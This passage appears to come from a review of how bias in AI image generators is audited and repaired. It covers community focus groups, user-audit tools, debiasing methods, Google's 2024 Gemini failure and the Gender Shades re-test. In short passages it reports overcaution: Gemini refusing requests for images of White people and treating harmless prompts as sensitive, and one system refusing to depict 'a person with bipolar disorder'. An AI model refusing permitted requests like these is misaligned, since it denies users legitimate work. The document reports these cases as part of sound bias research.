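Version 3 Medium comes closest of the four versions to matching the actual workforce, but it is no closer to equal shares of men and women than version 1.5. It showed many more women as teachers and social workers, which brought those jobs close to an even split. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. The labelling problem also limits the comparison. If version 3 Medium draws clearer faces, the software may mistake fewer women for men, which would make the results look less biased.

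Comparisons across companies don't show steady improvement. In *Beyond the Prompt*, FLUX.1-dev showed mostly women in most of the hospital jobs, while the newer Qwen-Image showed mostly men. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that Grok-2 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo produced too many men, and that images from unmodified prompts showed too many White people. Girrbach and colleagues found no noticeable advantage for larger models, and the five models they tested largely showed the same gender for a given prompt.

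There is less evidence on closed models. Gupta and Brown generated 20 images for each of five jobs with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. All 20 construction workers were men. Averaged over the five jobs, men made up 70% of the people, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but they used only one prompt phrasing for OpenAI's model and five for the others. They also couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the model's training or from steps outside the model, such as prompt rewriting.

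Park, Min and colleagues tested two successive OpenAI models with identical prompts. GPT-Image-2 produced slightly fewer stereotyped storyboards than GPT-Image-1.5 and slightly more stereotyped comics. The differences were 1 to 5 points, but with only about 70 images in each group, chance can easily cause differences of 10 points or more. None of these audits covers OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Images 2.5 or 2.6.

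## Review by the people depicted

An automated count can only find what its labels cover. Software that sorts faces into "male" and "female" can show that a generator draws too few women as engineers. It has no label for clothes worn in the style of the wrong region, or for a disabled person made to look helpless. People from the group shown can often recognise such errors at once. They can also recognise a dated picture, because someone who lives in Lahore knows what its shops look like today.

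In interviews and focus groups, researchers show images to a few people and ask open questions. In a user audit, ordinary users pick their own prompts and report what troubles them. A company can also consult a panel before release, while changes are still fairly easy to make, or recruit experts to provoke failures (red-teaming). Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, list some of the schemes companies have tried. In 2021, Twitter ran a "bias bounty", a contest to find bias in its image-cropping software, and OpenAI has a Red Teaming Network of outside testers.

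### Three community studies

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, worked with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups on one of the countries. In the first, participants discussed what makes a portrayal of their culture good or bad, and afterwards they suggested prompts. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts, rewording some to avoid irrelevant failures. For example, they used "People spending their day in Lahore" because "A day in Lahore" might produce only daylight. They ran each prompt through two of four generators, and in the second session each participant judged the images for four or five prompts.

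Participants described three kinds of failure. Some images missed the subject. The prompt "Heer Ranjha", the name of a love story from rural Punjab, produced a man dressed like a monarch and no woman. Other images showed a dominant culture instead of the one requested. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text instead of Bengali. Still others repeated stereotypes, such as dusty streets and poverty for the city of Peshawar.

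One Pakistani participant felt the images showed the region as it was 50 years ago. Another noticed old open-air markets but none of the upscale shopping areas that Pakistani cities now have. A count of men and women would miss dated depictions like these. As with the Neanderthals, though, the training pictures were not necessarily old. An Indian participant compared the images to tourists' photographs, and tourists today may photograph only the old markets.

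*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. The generators repeatedly reduced each disability to a stereotype, and participants had to keep rewording their prompts to get varied results. In the images they reviewed, disabled people mostly used wheelchairs and looked sad, lonely and inactive. According to Smith and colleagues, one system refused to make a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" because the request might break its content policy. An audit that only examines finished images would miss this refusal because there would be no image to label.

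For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held five focus groups with 25 Indian participants, mixing people from different regions. Participants wrote prompts in a survey, and the researchers ran the most common ones live in Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating four images per prompt. The groups discussed what the images got right and wrong, asked for follow-up prompts, and said whether they would show the images to people outside India as a good representation.

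The researchers used these discussions to identify two kinds of harm missing from existing lists. Exoticism means exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. For example, all the women in the images of a "middle-class Indian family" wore saris, while many of the men wore Western clothes. Participants tried other prompts but couldn't get rid of the saris. Cultural misappropriation means putting details from one culture or subculture in the wrong place, such as breakfast dishes from different parts of India on a single plate.

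Four images are enough to show that a generator can make a mistake, but not how often it does. If all four images in a set show the same fault, the 95% Wilson interval for its long-run frequency runs from about 51% to 100%. Qadri and colleagues accepted this limit in exchange for longer discussion of each image. Auditors can use a review like theirs to decide what to look for, then measure how common it is in a larger audit. Tian and colleagues begin to do this by combining automatic and human evaluation over a wider range of disabilities.

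### How user-audit tools work

Focus groups need researchers to run them. *WeAudit*, a web tool that Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed after interviewing users and AI practitioners, lets people audit a generator on their own. An audit goes like this:

1. The user enters one prompt, or two to compare side by side, and looks at the images.
2. If stuck, the user can open examples from past expert audits, return to earlier prompts, or see which topics other users have neglected.
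3. On finding a problem, the user files a report describing what the images show, why that could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected version would look like. The user can also indicate whether the problem concerns their own identity.
4. Other users discuss the report in a forum.
5. Another group of people checks whether the report is clear and whether they can understand why the images might be harmful.

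To evaluate the tool, the team had 45 students at a US university audit Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 40 minutes. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared images from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

Students who opened more expert examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). They may not have discovered more, because those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags students used for affected groups, and automated audits already count these attributes most often. The evaluation had no comparison group working without the tool, so it shows that students could use WeAudit to find and describe problems, but not how much the tool helped.

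The other measured outcomes concern people rather than images. Four months after the session, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said it had changed their awareness of bias. Ten industry practitioners reviewed the reports and found them useful. Three had taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool, and all ten were judging audits of someone else's product.

*MIRAGE*, a related tool by Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), compares generators instead of prompts. The user enters a prompt and explains why they chose it and what they expect to see. The tool first shows images from one generator, then adds images from three others and asks what the user had missed. In a first study with five participants, one person entered "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. After seeing all four sets, that person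 noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes.

In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) extended the study to 15 people aged 18 to 76. Several said the larger display made them look for overall patterns instead of inspecting single images. Some sessions used Portuguese or Chinese, and bilingual participants found that English prompts gave more accurate images. However, every participant saw the single generator first, so by the end they had also spent more time and seen more images. Some would probably have noticed new details by looking at the first set again. The researchers propose a larger controlled experiment to measure the benefit.

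AI can also help the auditors. In a study by Park and colleagues, 71 people tested shopping chatbots with and without AI assistants that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the auditors often accepted the AI's judgements and drafts with few changes. If the same happened with images, the reports could reflect the AI's output more than the views of the people depicted.

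### Whether reviewers find what other checks miss

Supporters of stakeholder review argue that it reveals problems that developers and automated audits overlook. The studies described so far contain convincing examples, but none tests the claim directly. A direct test would compare the problems found by an automated audit, the developer's staff and a community panel, each reviewing the same images independently. It would also have to count false alarms, since a longer list of problems may contain more of them.

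The best indirect evidence comes from *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a project led by Microsoft researchers. It involves three disability organisations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, another in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for little people. In earlier work with Thieme and colleagues, each organisation had compiled 400 photographs showing how its community wants to be seen. The blind community in Kenya, for example, wanted images of blind students and professionals, to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless.

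The researchers turned 100 of each organisation's photo descriptions into prompts for GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A leader from each organisation rated the images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), although one organisation didn't complete all 300 ratings. The researchers used these ratings to train a separate "community scorer" for each organisation, based on a small multimodal language model. They then compared the community scorers' ratings and several standard automatic scores with the leaders' ratings of images from 40 new prompts.

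The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings always put images in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. If no images are tied, a tau of 0.50 means the two sets agree on which image is better in 75% of pairs.

| Automatic score | Vision impairments, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
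| HPS v2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (a language model's rating of the match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Developers who relied on CLIPScore or HPS would learn almost nothing about which images these communities prefer. In the experiments described earlier, tuning generators on scores from the same family as HPS tended to turn the people depicted White. The community scorers did better, but their lead over LLaVAScore could be due to chance in all three groups once the researchers allowed for multiple comparisons. The results show that general quality scores miss what these communities value. Because none of the standard scores is a bias audit, the results don't show how much a well-designed audit of disability stereotypes would miss. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) presents a benchmark that may make such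 an audit possible.

### Disagreement within a community

Members of a group don't always see the same problems. In the South Asian study, participants from an oppressed caste described in detail how the images linked Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, with dirt and poverty. Other Indian participants did not bring this up. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh objected that images of "South Asia" looked Indian, while the Indian groups raised this less forcefully. A panel of "South Asians" could therefore approve or reject an image depending on who was invited.

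More recent work with Google's Gemini led to a similar conclusion. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) worked with 59 people from 19 countries to design and test a method for judging cultural sensitivity. Evaluators from eight countries, including Kazakhstan, Nigeria and South Korea, gave images numerical scores and explained their reactions. They agreed on some points and disagreed on others, both within and between countries. Workshop participants insisted that members of a culture should be the ones to evaluate images of it. The researchers didn't reduce the results to a single ranking because they thought that would hide the disagreements.

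Developers still need a way to decide which reports to act on, and a majority vote can overrule the people whose views the review is meant to gather. Suppose five people check each report, and only members of a group that makes up 10% of the checkers would recognise a certain insult. The chance that at least three of the five belong to that group is less than 1%, so the vote would almost always reject a valid report of it.

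Something like this may have happened in the WeAudit evaluation. On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why a report's author found the images harmful. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the problem while most checkers did not. The team suspects these reports came from people whose groups were underrepresented among the 84 checkers, 55 of whom identified as White. Several practitioners thought the forum discussions could complement majority votes, because people explained why they disagreed. One thought the discussions were better than the votes, especially for disputed reports.

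The disability organisations handled disagreement differently, by having members discuss the matter before one leader did the rating. This gives the community a clear position but leaves out dissent within the organisation and the views of people who don't belong to it. Even one person's ratings can vary. When the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated images a second time, the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, well short of perfect agreement.

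### Who takes part and who decides

The people who join a review may not be typical of those depicted. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English and recruited partly through academic mailing lists, and 17 of the 36 participants were academic researchers. The team warns that the group may mostly reflect urban, upper-class South Asians. Ghosh and colleagues recruited partly through their own social networks, and only one of their participants came from central India. The WeAudit team chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how well the tool works for those communities.

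Pay for participants varies widely. The South Asian study paid each participant the local equivalent of $300 for two sessions and a survey, or up to about $100 an hour. MIRAGE's participants received $15 for a session of about 45 minutes, or roughly $20 an hour. A fair rate for user audits is harder to set because much of the work doesn't lead to a report. WeAudit's users tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote especially valuable ones. Paying per report would leave the time spent searching unpaid, but one practitioner worried that paying for time would attract people who only pretend to search.

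It is also unclear how often the findings reach someone who can change a model. The researchers in the South Asian study worked at Google, which developed two of the four generators, but their paper reports no resulting change to either. Several practitioners who read the WeAudit reports said they would prioritize problems that surprised other users, and one explained that such problems might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues see this as a sign that a company may be protecting its reputation more than the people affected. Insults too familiar to surprise anyone could then remain a low priority.

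Critics of participation object more broadly that a company can consult a community, publish photographs of the workshop and change nothing, and that the consultation makes the product look more legitimate than it is. Even a sincere project may leave the important choices to researchers. Qadri and colleagues call their own study "community-centered rather than participatory" because they decided which images participants saw. One participant doubted that image generators could ever represent people fairly, given how much one-sided material already exists. Others wondered whether opting out would be better.

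One response is to give participants more control. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, because researcher-led evaluations tend to treat them as consumers. According to Tian and colleagues, such a community-driven evaluation revealed harmful stereotypes, a default to White people, and inaccurate or token depictions of disability. The three disability organisations went further by defining what a good image was before anyone measured quality.

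Another reply is that communities shouldn't have to depend on the developer's goodwill. Deng and colleagues suggest expanding tools like WeAudit so that users can organise and campaign independently, and they call for legal protection for outsiders who audit commercial systems. This answers the objection better than more workshops would, since outside auditors can publish findings that a company would rather ignore, although they can't retrain a closed model.

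Consultation can also be useful when participants have little influence. The complaints about Hindi text on Bangladesh's Language Day, for example, gave specific, checkable information. But a company that has collected such information shouldn't claim on that basis that it gave participants influence. Readers can look for signs of real influence, such as participants being able to choose the questions, the developer having to answer them, and changes to the product.

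### From ratings to better images

The focus groups and user audits provide evidence about finding problems, but they did not measure whether a generator's images improved afterwards. The community scorer project tested using the scorers as filters to improve what users see. For each new prompt, the researchers kept only the images from the three generators that the scorer rated 4 or higher. They then checked the results against the community leader's ratings.

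The untrained version of the same language model let through 95–100% of the images, good or bad. The community scorers let through only 20–50% of the images the leader had rated 1 or 2, and 69–90% of those rated 4 or 5. If a generator produced equal numbers of good and bad images, these rates would reduce the share of bad ones from 50% to between 18% and 42%. The reduction in bad images was statistically significant for all three communities.

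This is direct evidence that the filters improve the images users see, but it has important limits. The generators did not change, so a system would have to produce extra images to replace the rejected ones, and a user without the filter would see the same mistakes as before. The test was also a simulation with images the team had already collected. The leader whose ratings trained the scorer also judged the result, so it's uncertain whether other members of the community would see the same improvement. LLaVAScore came fairly close to the community scorers in ranking images, so a fairer test would compare the new filters with that score as well as with the untrained model, which rejected almost nothing.

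A filter of this kind could also create a new stereotype. If it learned that the leader liked pictures of blind students in classrooms, it might reject an equally respectful picture of a blind farmer. The researchers did not measure the variety of the remaining images. To spare the leaders distress, they had also removed images with deformed bodies before the leaders saw any, so they don't recommend relying on the scorers to catch the most offensive results.

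## Repairs made after an audit, and their side effects

Filtering finished images, as the community scorers do, leaves the generator unchanged. To change what it produces, a developer can add words to prompts, steer the image while it forms, edit or fine-tune the network's weights, or change the training pictures. Adding words takes a little extra software, while changing the pictures can mean training a new generator.

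### Adding words to the prompt

OpenAI made the simplest repair in July 2022, after early users of DALL·E 2 had flagged biased images. Its post *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a new technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which mention a person but no race or gender. The post doesn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign that said "BLACK". A similar unfinished prompt produced a sign that said "FEMALE". An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

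OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%. Neither would show how closely the images matched the world's population. OpenAI also declined to give New Scientist access for its own tests.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" because it left the culture behind the training data unchanged. That is true, but more varied images could still matter to the people who see them. A more practical weakness is that the repair exists only in OpenAI's software. If an open generator were repaired the same way, anyone could download the weights, run them without the added words, and get the original skew.

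### Steering the image as it forms

Fair Diffusion, the method that Friedrich and colleagues propose, leaves the user's prompt alone and changes the guidance instead:

1. The software checks the prompt against a table of jobs known to produce skewed images.
2. If it finds one, it chooses at random between steering towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse.
3. At each noise-removal step, it adds a correction, γ, to the usual guidance formula:

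ε̃ = ε(∅) + w × [ε(c) − ε(∅)] + γ

With even odds, about half the images should show women. A user who prefers to match the gender ratio of a workforce can set other odds, such as 70 to 30.

The team generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before steering, the median occupation in both the mostly male and the mostly female group was clearly outside a band of 46–54% women. After steering, both medians were inside it. Individual occupations still varied, partly by chance, since with 250 images even a balanced generator would miss that band about a fifth of the time. Other misses had clearer causes, such as the prompt for a dishwasher's face, which was hard to repair because "dishwasher" also means a machine.

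The method depends heavily on wording. Other steering phrases worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. Steering also slows the generator, because the network has to make extra noise estimates at every step. A table of known jobs doesn't help with jobs that are missing from it.

### Editing the network's weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the network itself, but only the part that connects words to regions of the image. In that part, grids of numbers called matrices convert the text encoder's output into signals for the rest of the network. The method looks for a new matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

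Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² (words to edit) + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖² (words to preserve)

Here c is the encoder's output for a word and W_old is the original matrix. The first sum moves an edited word, such as "doctor", to a new signal v. The second keeps the signals for other words where they were. To balance gender, the team sets the new signal to:

v = W_old × (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

The terms a₁ and a₂ are the encoder's outputs for "male" and "female", and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. Because the equation has an exact solution, an edit takes less than a minute and needs no training. The software then generates test images, counts the men and women with CLIP and adjusts the α values. Once the gender ratio for a job is within 5 percentage points of the target, the software moves that job to the list of words to preserve.

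The team measured the remaining skew as the difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total. Across 35 professions, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which is like going from a split of about 84 to 16 to one of 61 to 39. For sheriffs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.10. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a comparable result for gender with a related method, which could also make up to 300 edits of other kinds with little damage to unedited concepts.

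### Fine-tuning towards a target

Fine-tuning continues the network's training with a new goal. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, repeat these steps thousands of times:

1. Generate a batch of images, such as 24 for the same job.
2. Use a classifier to estimate the gender or race of each face.
3. Work out which faces would have to change for the batch to match the target with the least total change.
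4. Adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch, with penalties for altering the rest of the image or making faces unrealistic.

In the main experiments, Shen's team fine-tuned a small add-on to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left the image network unchanged. Fine-tuning took about 48 hours on eight high-end processors. The team used 1,000 occupations for fine-tuning and tested the result on 50 others. The table shows the gender scores for this method and several rivals that the team ran on the same test. The score is equivalent to the one Gandikota and colleagues used.

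| Repair | Average gender score | Equivalent share of the majority gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 83.5% |
| Sentence about fairness added to the prompt | 0.56 | 78% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.59 | 79.5% |
| Removing a gender direction from the encoder's output (debiasVL) | 0.98 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.23 | 61.5% |

With 60 images per job, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance alone, so the fine-tuned version was closer to balance than its score of 0.23 suggests.

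Concept editing did far worse here than in the test by Gandikota and colleagues, where it reached 0.22. The most likely reason is that Gandikota and colleagues tested the professions they had edited, whereas Shen and colleagues applied the edit to 37 occupations and tested a largely different set. The edit seems to reduce bias in the occupations it targets but has little effect on others. The prompts and classifiers also differed, and researchers comparing their own method with rival methods may tune their own more carefully.

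DebiasVL made Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost completely one-sided, but with the same kind of prompt it lowered the score of version 2.1 from 0.67 to 0.49. Because the same repair can affect two models differently, a developer has to repeat the audit whenever the underlying model changes.

### Repairs on newer models

All these results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the evidence for current models is thinner. In Park, An and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, writing a fairness instruction for each prompt lowered Qwen-Image's bias score by only about 6%. In FLUX.2, the shifted empty prompt that Kim and colleagues tested stopped guidance from favouring men, but it doesn't remove the skew the model has without guidance.

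The 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues describes several newer methods. FairGen, for example, checks the partly generated image and corrects it only if it is heading towards a biased result. The survey gives no before-and-after figures for these methods, and it notes that the code for some important ones is unavailable. It also finds no standard benchmark for repairs, and Smith and colleagues want one that measures image quality, how closely images follow the prompt, performance on new concepts and side effects, as well as the reduction in bias. Until researchers agree on such a test, developers should not assume that they will get the large improvements achieved on old models in 2023.

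### Changing the training pictures

In principle, a developer could correct the skew in the training data. One way is to label the people in the pictures and weight each picture by its group's target share divided by its actual share. If women are 10% of the engineers and the target is 50%, each picture of a woman gets a weight of 5 and each picture of a man gets 0.56. Each picture of a woman then counts nine times as much as each picture of a man, so the network learns what female engineers look like from relatively few pictures.

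OpenAI's content filter upset the balance of gendered words in DALL·E 2's data, and reweighting restored it. OpenAI used reweighting only to undo the filter's effect. The company called fixing the original dataset "a difficult sociotechnical task" and left it for later work.

Adding pictures of women might also do less than expected if their captions say "female engineer". The study by Seshadri and colleagues suggests that the generator's response to "engineer" depends mostly on captions that leave gender out. A developer would need to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures with those captions, or remove the gender words from some of the other captions.

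Adding newer pictures would do little by itself to repair dated depictions. It could reduce the part of a skew that comes from real changes in who does a job, but not the part that photographers, captions or guidance add. Recent pictures also don't always show modern scenes, since tourists still photograph old markets, so the developer would have to choose pictures for what they show.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of selecting training pictures by date, and none of the methods that Smith and colleagues review does this. The web search in ChatGPT Images 2.0 is another possible remedy, but it has no published test either. Better prompts may be enough for some subjects, since DALL·E 3 produced a more accurate Neanderthal from the rewritten "expert" prompts.

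### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failed repair was Google's. In early February 2024, the company added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini chatbot, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing historical images that were plainly wrong. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) lists Black Founding Fathers of the United States, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused requests for images of White people, and conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-White bias.

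On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the rest of Gemini available. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become so cautious that it treated harmless prompts as sensitive. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both.

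The first fault shows why one rule can't serve every prompt. A rule like OpenAI's from 2022 adds words about race and gender to prompts that have none. The prompt "a firefighter" leaves both open. "The Founding Fathers signing the Declaration of Independence" has no such words either, but the signers were all white men. Even working as designed, a rule that assigned a gender to each of four signers by coin toss would show four men in only one picture out of 16.

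A table of jobs has the same weakness if it matches "soldier" in a prompt about the German army in 1943. A better rule would first check whether the place, date or event in the prompt determines who should appear. If it does, the images should reflect who was actually there, rather than equal shares or today's population. Some prompts only partly determine this. For "a surgeon in 1900", a few of the surgeons shown could be women, but not half, and the developer may have no good figures for the period.

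The second fault needs a different fix. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a Black teacher should get exactly that. A repair for vague prompts therefore must not apply when the user is specific, and the generator must not refuse the request instead.

An audit that used only prompts like "a photo of an engineer" could have given Gemini an excellent score. To catch these errors, testers also needed historical prompts and prompts that named a group. In a memo to staff on 27 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better evaluations, more attempts to provoke failures and a stricter launch process. He hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, according to Michigan Public.

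About six months later, in August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users who wrote in English. The company cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, exercises to provoke failures and clear product principles. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new version would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors, limits that address risks other than bias. Google's announcement gave no error rates for historical prompts or for requests for White people, so outsiders could not tell from it how well Google had corrected the side effects of its earlier repair.

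### Shifts that nobody was aiming for

Gemini's errors were easy to see in a single image, but other side effects appear only if someone counts an attribute that the repair was not meant to change. When Shen and colleagues balanced race alone, the gender score worsened from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race together, both improved, but the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. They then added a target of 25% for older people and reached 24.8%. The target applied within each gender and racial group, so the generator could not meet it by making White women young and Black men old.

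This solution works only for attributes that someone thinks to include. The team also merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category, with a target of 25%, because its classifiers had trouble telling certain groups apart. A generator could reach that target without showing any Middle Eastern or Latino people.

Combinations of words can have their own biases. Gandikota and colleagues report that "person" produced 50% men but "successful person" produced 88%. Images of "a black person" were 48% male, compared with 96% for "a native american person". A repair that adds more Native Americans could therefore add mostly men, and one that balances a list of professions may do little to balance results for the many other phrases people type.

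Changing the gender of the people in an image can also leave the rest of the stereotype intact. Fair Diffusion and concept editing both aim to keep the scene as it was, which their creators present as an advantage. This helps a user who likes the composition, but if a model shows every engineer in a hard hat on a building site, it will still do so after the repair, with women as half of the engineers. Current models have other patterns that such a repair would leave uncorrected. In the four unrepaired generators that Kolli and colleagues tested, the pooled concentration score for age was 0.978 out of 1, which means that nearly all the people seemed to belong to the same age group. Pharmacists also kept their white coats at about the same rate when the prompt placed them somewhere unrelated to their work. A developer still has to judge which of these patterns are harmful, since a white coat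 is a reasonable clue to a pharmacist's job.

### Image quality and repairs that don't last

Shen and colleagues found that changing the image network, instead of only the text encoder, could spoil the texture of skin. The network could also learn to produce images that the classifier mislabeled, counting them as one gender when the lead author saw the other. An automated audit would record these as successes, which is a good reason for people to check some of the repaired images. Even the recommended version of the repair sometimes made images less natural and cartoons noisier, and it seemed to draw the rapper Snoop Dogg less accurately. These observations come from one author's inspection of a small set of images, and the original model made unnatural images too.

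Repairs may also disappear when other people adapt an open model. Shen's team released its repair as separate add-ons, so users can leave them out. An edit to the weights is harder to remove on purpose, but later fine-tuning could weaken it by accident. A hobbyist who trains the edited model on a few thousand new pictures normally uses the standard training formula, which fits the model to those pictures and does nothing to preserve the earlier balance. If most of the engineers in those pictures are men, the skew could return.

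It is unknown how quickly further training by others undoes these repairs, because none of the three teams that developed them reports testing this. A simple test would be to repair a model, fine-tune it on an unrelated art style and repeat the original audit. Until someone does this, an audit of a repaired model is weak evidence about the versions that other people build from it.

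## Whether audits make developers act

Developers can repair some of the skew in their generators, at least on older models. An audit leads them to do so only if it completes a chain of five steps:

1. **Access:** the auditor can examine the data or run the product.
2. **Finding:** the auditor measures a problem well enough that the developer can't dismiss it as noise.
3. **Publication:** the developer, and usually the public, learns of the result.
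4. **Response:** the developer changes something.
5. **Re-test:** someone repeats the same test and finds that the product has improved.

Most of the audits of image generators described so far end at the third step. Even a complete chain doesn't show whether the developer would have made the same change without the audit.

### Gender Shades and its re-test

The strongest precedent comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold these products to other developers, so the auditors could get access as customers. They used portraits of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and of darker- and lighter-skinned people. All three products made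 the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

The auditors sent the companies the paper, without company names, on 19 December 2017, and the press reported the results about seven weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

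| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

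Several details suggest that the audit caused at least some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men, for whom the products already worked well. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not audited, still had error rates similar to those of the audited companies a year earlier, so the improvement was probably not just part of an industry-wide trend.

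The re-test's main weakness is that it has no 2017 figures for the two added companies, Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have fallen by about as many points as Microsoft's without Amazon being in the audit. They were also a poor control group, because Kairos had publicly responded to *Gender Shades* and the American Civil Liberties Union had run its own audit of Amazon's product. With five companies and no random assignment, the re-test is good evidence that the audit mattered but can't show how much.

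It also covers only one task. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the product, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. On a test similar to the re-test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the re-test, because it counted only the guesses in which its software was more than 99% confident.

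Auditing image generators is harder than auditing the face-analysis products tested in *Gender Shades*. Each portrait in that audit had a known answer, and no company would defend misclassifying the gender of a third of darker-skinned women. Generated images have no known answer to check against, so a developer can dispute the audit's target, the wording of its prompts or its labels. The face-analysis companies also sold nearly the same service, and *Gender Shades* ranked them by name, which gave each a commercial reason to catch up. Customers choosing an image generator may care more about image quality than about bias.

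### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The most drastic response to an audit of training pictures came in December 2023, when LAION withdrew its LAION-5B collection because of illegal material, not stereotypes. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that software compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Thiel could do this work because LAION had published its list of links.

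LAION took the collection offline on 19 December, as soon as it learned of the report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution and added that EU data protection law required the immediate deletion of such material.

An earlier audit drew a much weaker response. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues found that searching LAION-400M for ordinary words for South Asian and Latin American women returned pornography. The following year, Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that audit in their paper on LAION-5B and warned that models trained on it without further curation could reinforce stereotypes. They still released LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large as LAION-400M. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that companies later trained commercial models on LAION-5B, although its makers had advised against using it in deployed systems without a careful study of possible biases.

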